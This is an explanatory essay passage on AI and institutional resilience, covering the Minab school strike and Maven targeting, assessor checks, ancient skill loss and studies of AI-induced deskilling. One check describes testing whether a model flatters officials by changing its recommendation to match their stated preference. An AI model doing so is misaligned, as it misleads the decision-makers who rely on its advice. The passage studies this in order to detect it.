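Censorship distorts the advice at an earlier stage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that autocracies are probably at least as prone to biased data as democracies, and that their leaders are badly placed to notice. AI may then feed a regime's own ideology back to it as a finding. *Spirals of Delusion* did not measure these effects, but the political scientist Eddie Yang has since tested part of its argument. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism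 ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Yang applied a Chinese social media company's real censorship model to 10 million posts from the social network Weibo. Yang found that machine learning does not let a government see what the public wants while still suppressing dissent.

A ruler can try to get around this, for example with secret opinion polls, but frightened people may lie to pollsters too. The larger danger for any government, democratic or not, is that offices using the same AI model will share its errors, as banks do when they use the same model and all refuse the same applicants. If three ministries report a good harvest, they may all be repeating one model's estimate rather than confirming it independently.

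### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian state media have given higher figures.

The school had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and US databases still listed the site as military. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them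 in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw the note. *Pentagon stays quiet about attack on Iranian school* (Frankel, 2026) reports that a US official gave the Associated Press much the same account.

Most of this comes from anonymous officials, but several news organisations heard it separately and the satellite images support it. There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible, although President Trump has said he doesn't think it was. Investigators concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk, and a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

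Accounts differ on what AI contributed. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data and suggests targets. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff fed the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it isn't clear why. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials bypassed them for "expediency".

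The two accounts may concern different software, so both could be true, but they call for different repairs. If there were no alerts, somebody should build them, but adding more would not help if officials overrode the ones they had.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and this has reportedly caught some already. Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but he thought the principle that "a human makes the final decision" had held. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) rightly points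 out that someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether the principle held. The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but that doesn't establish it either.

Others think that more AI would have saved the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blame the human analysts. Software that compared old and new satellite images could have spotted the new walls, and an internet search would have found the school, which had a website and appeared on Google Maps. This argument is persuasive about the stale record, which people created and failed to correct, but less so about the months before the strike, when the military had AI and evidently did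 not use it to check the record.

Speed probably mattered as well. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That rate alone doesn't prove that review was careless, because planners prepare such lists in advance and many people can share the work. But US Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, who would have had less than three minutes per target even working 48 hours without a break. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed Minab. At ten minutes per target, 21 people could have run an internet search on all 1,000 in one working day.

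*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven's targeting has reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths doesn't show that AI caused it, since campaigns differ in scale and targets. But people who claim the system protects civilians should be able to produce figures that support the claim.

The aftermath may be a case of gain from delay. By September the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department would withhold it until after the November midterm elections. A Senate committee had already voted to limit the defence secretary's travel funds until he released it, according to Amnesty International USA. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the Pentagon had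 still not released its findings by 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, so the elections can't be the whole explanation. Most of what the public knows came from journalists and their sources, which fits the view of Farrell and colleagues that democracies have more ways to discover an error. The government has not yet admitted this error, even though it has been discovered.

### Checks an assessor can run

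The most direct check is to compare AI advice with raw data. Someone who has not seen the recommendation should look at recent images, visit the site or telephone the people there. The cases should be chosen at random, because staff tend to pick tidy ones. If 2% of the records behind a system are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one bad record, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The raw data must be independent of the records being checked, because a second database copied from the first would also have listed Minab as a military site.

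Testing whether a model flatters its users takes little effort. An evaluator can give it the same facts twice, once as an official who wants to keep an old bridge open and once as an official who wants to close it, and see whether the recommendation changes. Repeating this for twenty past decisions with known outcomes is enough for a first impression. If the recommendation changes to match the official's preference in eight of the twenty, leaders should stop treating the model's agreement as evidence. The test will not find an error that the model makes no matter who is asking, so it can't replace the check against raw data.

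An assessor can test whether warnings reach decision-makers by planting a false one. With the agreement of someone senior, the assessor enters a realistic report at the lowest level of the system, for example of a failed pump or an empty warehouse, and records how far it gets and how long it takes. If four of ten reports reach the director, the useful finding is where the other six stopped. The assessor must be able to withdraw a report before anyone's response to it causes harm, and should never plant one in a live targeting or emergency system. Staff who expect a test will behave better than usual, so the results are likely to overstate how well warnings get through.

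People who bring bad news need protection, such as a route to an inspector whom their manager can't dismiss. This helps only where fear is the obstacle. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab wrote them down, apparently without fear, but the note didn't get through because two systems were not connected. An assessor should therefore ask what happened to the last five warnings before recommending a hotline.

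Checking whether warnings lead to action requires a record of each one, with the date, who received it, what they decided and why. Anyone who overrides an alert should have to give their name and a written reason. If officials override 95% of alerts, either the threshold is wrong or they have stopped reading the alerts, and a few dozen of their reasons will usually show which. Someone outside the chain of command has to read the record, because leaders who gain from delay won't report themselves. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule, with a deadline fixed in advance, would at least prevent the people embarrassed by the findings from choosing when to publish them.

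## Identifying knowledge that a society could lose

Even if a government believes a warning and funds a repair, the repair can fail because nobody knows how to do it any more. Greece lost writing after its palaces fell, and much of Britain lost wheel-made pottery and mortared stone after Roman rule ended. In both places, the people who paid for these skills disappeared first, and the knowledge seems to have died out afterwards.

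### Writing in Greece

Linear B, the script of the Mycenaean palaces, had 59 core signs for syllables and vowels, plus pictorial signs for goods such as oil and cloth. Officials wrote Greek with it for 200 to 250 years, almost entirely to keep accounts. By comparing handwriting, specialists have identified 38 to 42 writers at Pylos, though there may have been as many as 50 (Evrenopoulos 2024, *Scribes and their handnotes*). The script disappeared with the palaces around 1200 BCE. The next known writing in Greece, which is alphabetic, dates from the eighth century BCE, some four centuries later.

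Palaima's *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy* counts only nine of the 4,806 Linear B inscriptions known in the 1980s that might have had nothing to do with administration. All nine were painted on cups or other vessels. As far as the finds show, users of Linear B did not scratch their names on their own pots, though later Greeks often did once they had the alphabet. The older Cretan script from which Linear B developed had a wider range of uses. At least 40 of its 1,423 inscriptions are on religious or decorative objects, such as gold pins and stone vessels for offerings.

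The writers at Pylos were administrators who learned to write for their work, and the tablets mention many trades but no scribes. Pluta (2011), in *Aegean Bronze Age Literacy and Its Consequences*, thinks that these administrators taught newcomers individually, as the need arose. Kings also had a reason to keep the number of writers small. The tablets carried no seals to prove they were genuine, so a record could be trusted only if few people could have written it. Once there were no palace stores to count, nobody had a reason to employ a writer or train a new one, and one generation without pupils would have been enough to end the skill.

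Steele (2024), in *Exploring Writing Systems and Practices in the Bronze Age Aegean*, concludes that Linear B was vulnerable because it had only one use, while writing survived upheaval on Cyprus partly because it had so many. People there used a related script for epitaphs, offerings to gods, contracts and marks on pots, and it was still in use in the late third century BCE. That script had 55 or 56 signs and was about as hard to learn as Linear B, so difficulty doesn't explain the loss. The comparison is imperfect because Cyprus seems to have been less centralised and may have had less to lose when any one centre fell.

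Scholars still argue over how restricted Mycenaean literacy was. The Linear B tablets survive only because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked the clay, and any letters on parchment or wood would have rotted. Kelder (2024), in *Epigraphy, Archaeology, and our Understanding of the Mycenaean World*, warns that this may have skewed our picture of Mycenaean society. A ship that sank off southern Turkey in the 14th century BCE carried a folding wooden writing tablet, and bronze hinges from Pylos and Knossos may come from similar tablets. Steele takes this evidence seriously but still thinks Linear B was mainly for administration. *Literacy in the Late Bronze Age Aegean* reaches much the same conclusion and argues that Mycenaean law was oral.

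The argument that writing disappeared because few people could write can easily become circular, since some scholars have cited its sudden loss as evidence that few people could write. The explanation therefore needs other support, which the count of inscriptions and the comparison with Cyprus provide. Lost letters on parchment would not change the explanation much if the same officials wrote them.

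### Pots and mortar in Britain

In Roman Britain, potters used a fast wheel and sold their pots across whole regions, and builders set stone and brick in lime mortar. Roman rule ended around 410 CE, and within a few decades both crafts had almost disappeared. People made pots by hand or did without them, and they built in timber. The historian Ward-Perkins argues that Romans had relied so heavily on specialists that local work could not easily replace them.

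The potters may have lost their customers rather than their knowledge. A wheel and a large kiln pay for themselves only if the potter can sell a great many pots, which requires towns, safe roads and coins. Much of the coin in Britain had arrived as soldiers' pay, and those payments stopped.

Demand for stone building later returned, which helps to separate the two explanations. In 674 Benedict Biscop, a Northumbrian nobleman who had become a monk, founded a monastery at Wearmouth in northern England and wanted a stone church. According to Bede, a monk of the same community, Biscop had to fetch masons from Gaul, and later glassmakers, who taught the English their craft. By then a patron could afford a stone church, but nobody, at least in the north, knew how to build one. (Missionaries from Rome had brought mortared building back to Kent around 600.) Most likely, demand disappeared first,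 and the knowledge was lost when the last masons died, having had no reason to take apprentices. Britain could recover the craft because it had survived in Gaul.

A book alone would probably not have saved the skill of making Roman mortar. The Roman architect Vitruvius wrote down the proportions, three parts pit sand to one part lime, and his text survived. But a builder must also judge when the limestone has burned long enough and how wet the mix should be, and people learn that by working beside someone who already knows. Know-how that people pass on by practice and example, without writing all of it down, is called tacit knowledge.

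Even the accounts kept on tablets at Pylos relied on unwritten knowledge. One writer used the sign "O" to abbreviate "appendages", while writers who dealt with taxes used it for "debt". Evrenopoulos regards the tablets as hasty notes that an outsider could hardly have followed without talking to the people who made them.

### How many learners a skill needs

Neither case shows how many people a skill needs if it is to survive. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a formula. Suppose that everyone in a population tries to copy its most skilled member, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most of the copies turn out worse than the original, and a few turn out better. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

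−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α (alpha) is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the person copied, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β (beta) is how widely the results vary. N is the number of people learning the skill who can learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which appears because the model uses the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose average lies 0.577β above its peak.

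The formula combines a gain and a loss. In a group of N people, the best is expected to be β × ln N better than the average. An average copy of that person is α − 0.577β worse than the original. Skill improves when the gain is larger than the loss, which requires more than

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

learners. If α/β is 8, the threshold is about 1,700 people. If it is 9, the threshold is about 4,550. Each further step of one multiplies the number by about 2.7.

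A fall in population can therefore slow the improvement of one skill and cause another to decline. Take β as 1 and suppose that the number of learners drops from 5,000 to 1,000. A skill with an α of 7 was improving by 2.1 units a generation and now improves by 0.5. A skill with an α of 9 was improving by 0.1 and now declines by 1.5. The decline continues until people are left with something easier to learn.

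### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. If men and women did different work, and we exclude children and old people, about 800 people would have been learning any one skill. Under the model, every skill with an α/β above about 7.3 should decline in a group of that size.

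The archaeological record seems to fit the model. At Rocky Cape, a site on the north coast, there were three stone tools for each bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for each one 3,000 years later, and then the bone tools disappear. Fish bones disappear from sites across the island at about the same time. European visitors recorded about 24 kinds of tool in Tasmania, while people on the mainland had most of these and hundreds more. Stone tools, which are presumably easier to learn to make, gradually improved. Cold weather is a poor explanation for the losses, because people in colder Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, had bows, fishing nets and sewn clothing. They also kept in touch with the much larger population to their north. The model assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, so it doesn't imply that Tasmanians were worse learners.

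Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, objected that this was not a harmful loss. In Read's view, the Tasmanians' tools were sufficient for what they did, and people usually drop a skill because they have changed how they get food or which technology they use. Read considered a shortage of experts to imitate a less likely cause.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, went further. They say that the bone point is the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and it takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on doing harder things, such as weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes. (Henrich's description of the boats is much less flattering: crude rafts that women often had to pull along while swimming.)

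They also reject the assumption that everyone copies the best person. They argue that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents, and in simulations where people learn only from a parent, population size has no effect on skill. A group that loses its best net-makers also doesn't have to give up nets, because its members can practise more or accept catching 90 fish a day instead of 100.

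Henrich had answered a similar criticism from Read in 2006, and *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, replies to the newer one. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p. With p at 0.2, the decline of 1.5 units in the example above becomes 0.3, but the threshold doesn't change. Population size stops mattering only if p is zero, and field studies suggest that it isn't. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, say that they learned most skills from their parents, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. The reply is also right that a small loss of knowledge can make a tool useless, since a bow can't shoot without a bowstring. But it leaves the Tasmanian archaeology for a separate paper, so it doesn't answer the point about bone.

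Comparisons of living societies give mixed evidence on whether population size affects the complexity of toolkits. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and six of them found no effect of population. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that the risk of food shortage is a better predictor of toolkit complexity among hunter-gatherers than population size. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that the result can also depend on what counts as complex. Henrich's side replies that a census is the wrong measure because the number of people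 who share knowledge is what matters, which is a fair point but makes the theory harder to refute.

Laboratory tests support the model better. Several teams have had groups of different sizes learn to tie knots, solve jigsaw puzzles or build virtual totem poles. According to a summary by Henrich and colleagues, some of whom also ran the experiments, larger groups usually ended up with better results, and small groups were more likely to lose what their members had first been shown. In one experiment, people saw how to make both a simple tool and a complex, more rewarding one. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and permanently lose the complex one. One study found no effect of group size, perhaps because its task was too easy. The experiments show that the mechanism can operate, but they don't show that it operated in Tasmania, because laboratory tasks are very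 different from thousands of years of life on an island.

Having few learners is therefore a plausible danger, but 1,700 is not a safety limit for any real skill. Pylos sustained Linear B with about 40 writers. If they learned only from one another, then by the formula they could sustain a skill with an α/β of at most 4.3. So either direct teaching kept copying errors low, or the model does not fit specialists. The model also has no term for an employer, and Linear B seems to have ended because its writers lost theirs.

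### Five questions for a skill today

The cases suggest five questions to ask about any skill that an essential function needs:

1. How many people can do it without help, and how many of them could teach it?
2. Does one institution employ them all?
3. Could a newcomer learn it from documents alone?
4. How long does training take, compared with how soon the present experts will leave?
5. Does daily demand keep it alive, and if not, does anyone pay for practice?

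A society can be close to losing a skill while it still has enough specialists for its current work. Suppose an agency has 30 specialists, two retire each year, and training takes five years. It needs ten trainees at any time to keep the number of specialists steady. If it stops training for ten years to save money, it will still have ten specialists and may not notice a shortage. But if it then resumes training, the first new specialists will qualify five years later, just as the last of the original 30 retires.

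The answers are very different for restarting a national power grid after a total blackout and for reading medical scans without AI. To restart a grid, engineers start a few power stations that need no outside electricity, use those to start others, and reconnect customers in blocks small enough not to bring the grid down again. The entries below are rough judgements for a medium-sized European country, and an assessor would replace them with real counts.

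| Question | Restarting the grid | Reading scans without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Perhaps dozens in the control rooms | Thousands |
| One employer | Mostly the grid operator | No, many hospitals |
| Documents alone | Partly, since there are written plans | No, trainees need supervised cases |
| Training | Years of control-room experience | About ten years, with medical school |
| Daily demand | None | High, for now |

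Grid restart looks more fragile because few people can do it, most of them work for one operator, and they never do it in their daily work. But operators know they will rarely need the skill, so they can rehearse it on simulators. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, both countries had most of it back by the next morning, with help from lines to France and Morocco. Paid practice can partly replace daily use in keeping a skill alive, and a neighbour that still has power can help with a restart, as Gaul helped Biscop.

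The skill of reading medical scans seems safe largely because radiologists are in demand, but that could change within a few years. If hospitals let AI clear the normal scans and show radiologists only the suspicious ones, fewer radiologists might be able to read a full day's list alone, even if their total number grew. An assessor should count the people who have done the whole task unaided in the past year, because a count based on job titles would miss this change.

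### Whether AI counts as extra teachers

An AI system that stores know-how could work like a large number of extra teachers. It can answer trainees' questions at any hour and remain available after human experts retire. It may also hold some tacit knowledge. A system trained on a million scans labelled by radiologists can pick up judgements that none of them ever put into words, whereas Vitruvius's book could not capture this kind of knowledge about mortar. But a system that makes such a judgement well may still be unable to explain it to a beginner, in which case it replaces an expert without training a new one.

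Henrich's model describes people copying people, but it also suggests what to look for when people learn from AI. Good tutoring lowers α. If α/β fell from 8 to 6, the number of learners needed to maintain a skill would drop from about 1,700 to about 230. But learners who all consult the same system may also start to work in the same way, which lowers β. If α and β both fell by a quarter, the ratio would still be 8 and the threshold would not change. If α fell by a quarter and β by half, the ratio would be 12, and the skill would need more than 90,000 learners. These figures are only illustrations, but losing variation is a reasonable concern because improvements in the model come from people who happen to do something differently.

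The same system could also become the only place a skill survives, as the palace was for writing, if people ask it for the answer each time and stop learning how to find it themselves. A supplier's bankruptcy or an export order like the one of June 2026 could then cut every customer off from that skill at once. A hospital that had downloaded the model to its own machines would still need someone who could recognise a wrong answer.

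Experiments have begun to measure how much people learn while using AI, but an organisation can also test its own staff. It can take ten people who learned a task with AI, switch the system off, and ask them to do the task and then teach it to a beginner. If most of them can, they have learned the skill by using AI, and losing the system would make training slower. If hardly any can, they depend on the system for the skill, and the organisation should start training people while it still employs someone who learned the task without AI.

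## Measuring whether people lose skills when AI does the work

If staff can't do a task once the AI is off, their employer still doesn't know whether they lost the skill by relying on the AI or never learned it. A test that detects one of these problems can easily miss the other.

### What a sound test needs

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. To detect it, a researcher has to test the same people without the AI twice, once before they start using it and again after enough time for a skill to fade, on cases of similar difficulty. The researcher also needs to test similar people who never had the AI, because performance changes for other reasons too. If radiologists who use AI go from finding 80% of tumours unaided to 74%, while colleagues without it go from 80% to 78%, the AI accounts for only four of the six percentage points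 lost.

Trainees can't lose a skill they don't yet have, but AI may slow their learning. Suppose trainees who use AI raise their average test score from 40% to 55% in a year, while those who don't use it go from 40% to 65%. Testing only the AI users would show improvement, but not that they are ten points behind where they would otherwise be. Failing to learn a skill may be a more serious problem for a society than losing one, because people can often recover a lost skill with practice but need a teacher to learn a new one.

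Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the same person can be both an expert and a beginner. A programmer with twenty years' experience is a beginner with a code library (a collection of ready-made code) that he has never used. Fan adds that the largest datasets are of little help because AI companies can see what millions of people ask for and what they get, but not what those people could do alone. Experiments measure that directly, but the ones Fan reviews had about a thousand participants at most.

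### The colonoscopy studies

Colonoscopy is an unusually good place to look for deskilling. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals routinely record the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor can switch these systems off.

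Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 but kept doing some examinations without it. They compared 1,443 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large.

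Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, sets out the main objections. The patients before and after were different people, and it isn't clear that the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The best-documented difference, that women made up 62% of the earlier patients and 55% of the later ones, doesn't explain the drop, because men are more likely to have adenomas and the change should have raised detection. The missing withdrawal times, which record how long the doctor looks while drawing the camera back out, are a bigger problem. If the clinics were busier that winter and doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could play a part.

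Another objection is that other outcomes did not significantly worsen, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find hard to square with genuine skill loss. But the number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of a fifth, about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, and it missed statistical significance only narrowly. Advanced adenomas did hold steady, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Large growths are easier to see, so a loss of vigilance would probably show up first in the small ones. (Six and eight are also too few to tell us much.)

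Some commentators have drawn conclusions that the study doesn't support. It included too few examinations per doctor to compare individuals, but a specialist in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* says that the best doctors' performance fell the most.

A longer study in Japan found no decline in unaided detection over three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched cases, half with AI and half without, from a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better even without the AI, while weaker ones stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, notes that the study covered a single hospital, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI on its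 research team. Doctors could also have improved for unrelated reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a sound test of skill loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

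| Study | Doctors | When they worked unaided | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | While using AI in other examinations | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Japan | No beginners | While AI was in use in other rooms | No decline over three years |
| Norway | 6 experienced | After the AI was removed | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Norway | 7 less experienced | After the AI was removed | 31.9% to 36.3% |

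With the AI on, the less experienced Norwegians reached 39.5%, while the experienced ones did no better than before. Neither group's unaided results changed significantly. The apparent rise among the less experienced largely disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors who found fewer polyps did a smaller share of the examinations in the last phase.

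Despite the finding of "no significant change", the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a small gain to a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as bad as in Poland. The less experienced group had about 17 months more practice by the last phase than in the first, so one might have expected them to improve. Since every doctor in the trial used the AI, nobody can tell whether they would have improved more without it. Three of them also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

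Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI in their other examinations. The Japanese results count against this explanation, because AI was also in use there throughout. Even a temporary loss could still matter in an outage, because doctors would have been using AI the day before, and the Polish study is the closest to that situation. On present evidence, a short-term drop of several points is possible, but no lasting drop has been found.

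### Learning with the answer at hand

The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is stronger, partly because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant. By Fan's account, those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish significantly faster. Screen recordings suggested that the way developers used the AI mattered. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who had the AI write or debug the code scored far below those who stayed mentally engaged. However, these groups were small, and the developers chose for themselves how to use the AI.

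*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

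That gap probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. A second experiment fixed the problem by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could have been due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found worse results once the AI was removed. So the evidence that unaided performance suffers is stronger than the evidence that people give up sooner.

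In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because the people who chose hints may have differed from the others in who they were or how hard they tried. Such differences must explain why the 12% who said they never used the AI solved 89%, more than the comparison group, since neither group had help from AI.

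These adults had probably missed a warm-up that the others got, or become used to immediate answers, rather than forgotten fractions in fifteen minutes. The experiments show how a loss of skill could start, but they can't show whether it builds up over years.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, August 2026) tried to find out which aspects of AI use affect learning. In the study, 124 people used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed one object's correct place, for a deduction of either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point. People without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with the larger deduction by 1.66, and those with the smaller deduction by 1.32. This order fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the differences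 are statistically weak.

People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking the AI improved more, although the effect was only just statistically significant. Each extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The number of requests did not predict improvement. When Wu and colleagues used scores from the middle phase to predict people's final unaided scores, the predictions were too high for those who had used the AI and slightly too low for the rest. An employer who judges staff by their AI-assisted results is likely to overestimate what they can do unaided.

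### Tutors that help and tutors that harm

The design of an AI can matter more to people's skills than whether they have it. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with plain GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without it. Those who used GPT-4 with instructions to give hints and withhold solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. A deployer could make the same change without training a new model.

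Some trials from 2026 found that AI clearly improved people's skills. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains lasted for people who had asked for explanations but not for those who had the assistant write text for them. In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, learners practised empathetic conversation while the AI only assessed and guided them, and their skills improved by almost one standard deviation.

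Giving less help isn't always better. Alsaiari and colleagues compared types of AI feedback over a semester and found that students who got only questions to reflect on were the least likely to revise their work. Beginners often didn't know what to do with these questions. The design of the AI tool also seems to matter. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more from a purpose-built learning system than from a plain assistant, though they were tested immediately afterwards.

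Few of these trials waited long before testing. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Whether the test is supervised also matters. On one learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions, unsupervised test scores rose after ChatGPT came out, but supervised tests showed that students remembered less. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were learning more.

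### How shared knowledge could disappear

These experiments all measure individuals, but Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens to a community's knowledge when every member makes a little less effort to learn. Unlike Henrich's model, which was about how well people copy a skill, theirs is about why people would make the effort to learn one.

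In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as this patient's symptoms. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult patient learns about that patient and also adds slightly to general medical knowledge. The doctor benefits from learning about the patient, but the addition to general knowledge mostly benefits other doctors, so nobody takes it into account when deciding how hard to think. When AI advice about the case replaces the doctor's effort, that addition is lost too.

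The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is high when errors are small. At precision τ, the chance that an estimate lands within one unit of the truth is G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at 4. In the simplest version, a person's expected payoff is

G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α, where Y = s + λe + a

X is the precision of general knowledge and Y is the precision of knowledge about the case. Y is the sum of what the person knows without trying (s), what they learn through effort e (λe) and what the AI contributes (a). The last term of the payoff is the burden of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that burden rises with effort.

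Suppose Y is 1 without AI. Learning enough to raise it to 2 increases G(Y) from 68% to 84%, a gain of 16 points. If AI has already raised Y to 4, the same amount of learning raises it to 5 and increases G(Y) from 95.4% to 97.5%, a gain of only about 2 points. People therefore study less, which is a sensible choice for each of them.

General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. Its precision in the next period, X′, follows

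1/X′ = 1/(X + gE) + Σ²

Here E is the total effort of everyone who shares the knowledge, g is how much that effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Because the payoff multiplies G(X) by G(Y), even perfect advice about a case is worthless once X reaches zero.

Whether X gets there depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When X is small, the amount that goes out of date each period is proportional to X², while new effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). Knowledge therefore recovers if ε is below 4 and keeps shrinking if ε is above 4. For example, if X halves, the loss per period falls to a quarter, while effort falls to a half if ε is 2 and to an eighth if ε is 6.

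Below that line, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but a community that has any knowledge doesn't get trapped at zero. Above it, a community that starts with too little knowledge eventually loses it all, and once the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, every community does. Long-run welfare can rise with accuracy at first, but it starts to fall either well before that threshold or close to it, depending on the other parameters.

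An elasticity of 4 is high. It means a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. Doctors, who face exams, licensing and lawsuits, probably respond much less. Someone deciding whether to read a software manual might well respond more.

### Policies and replies

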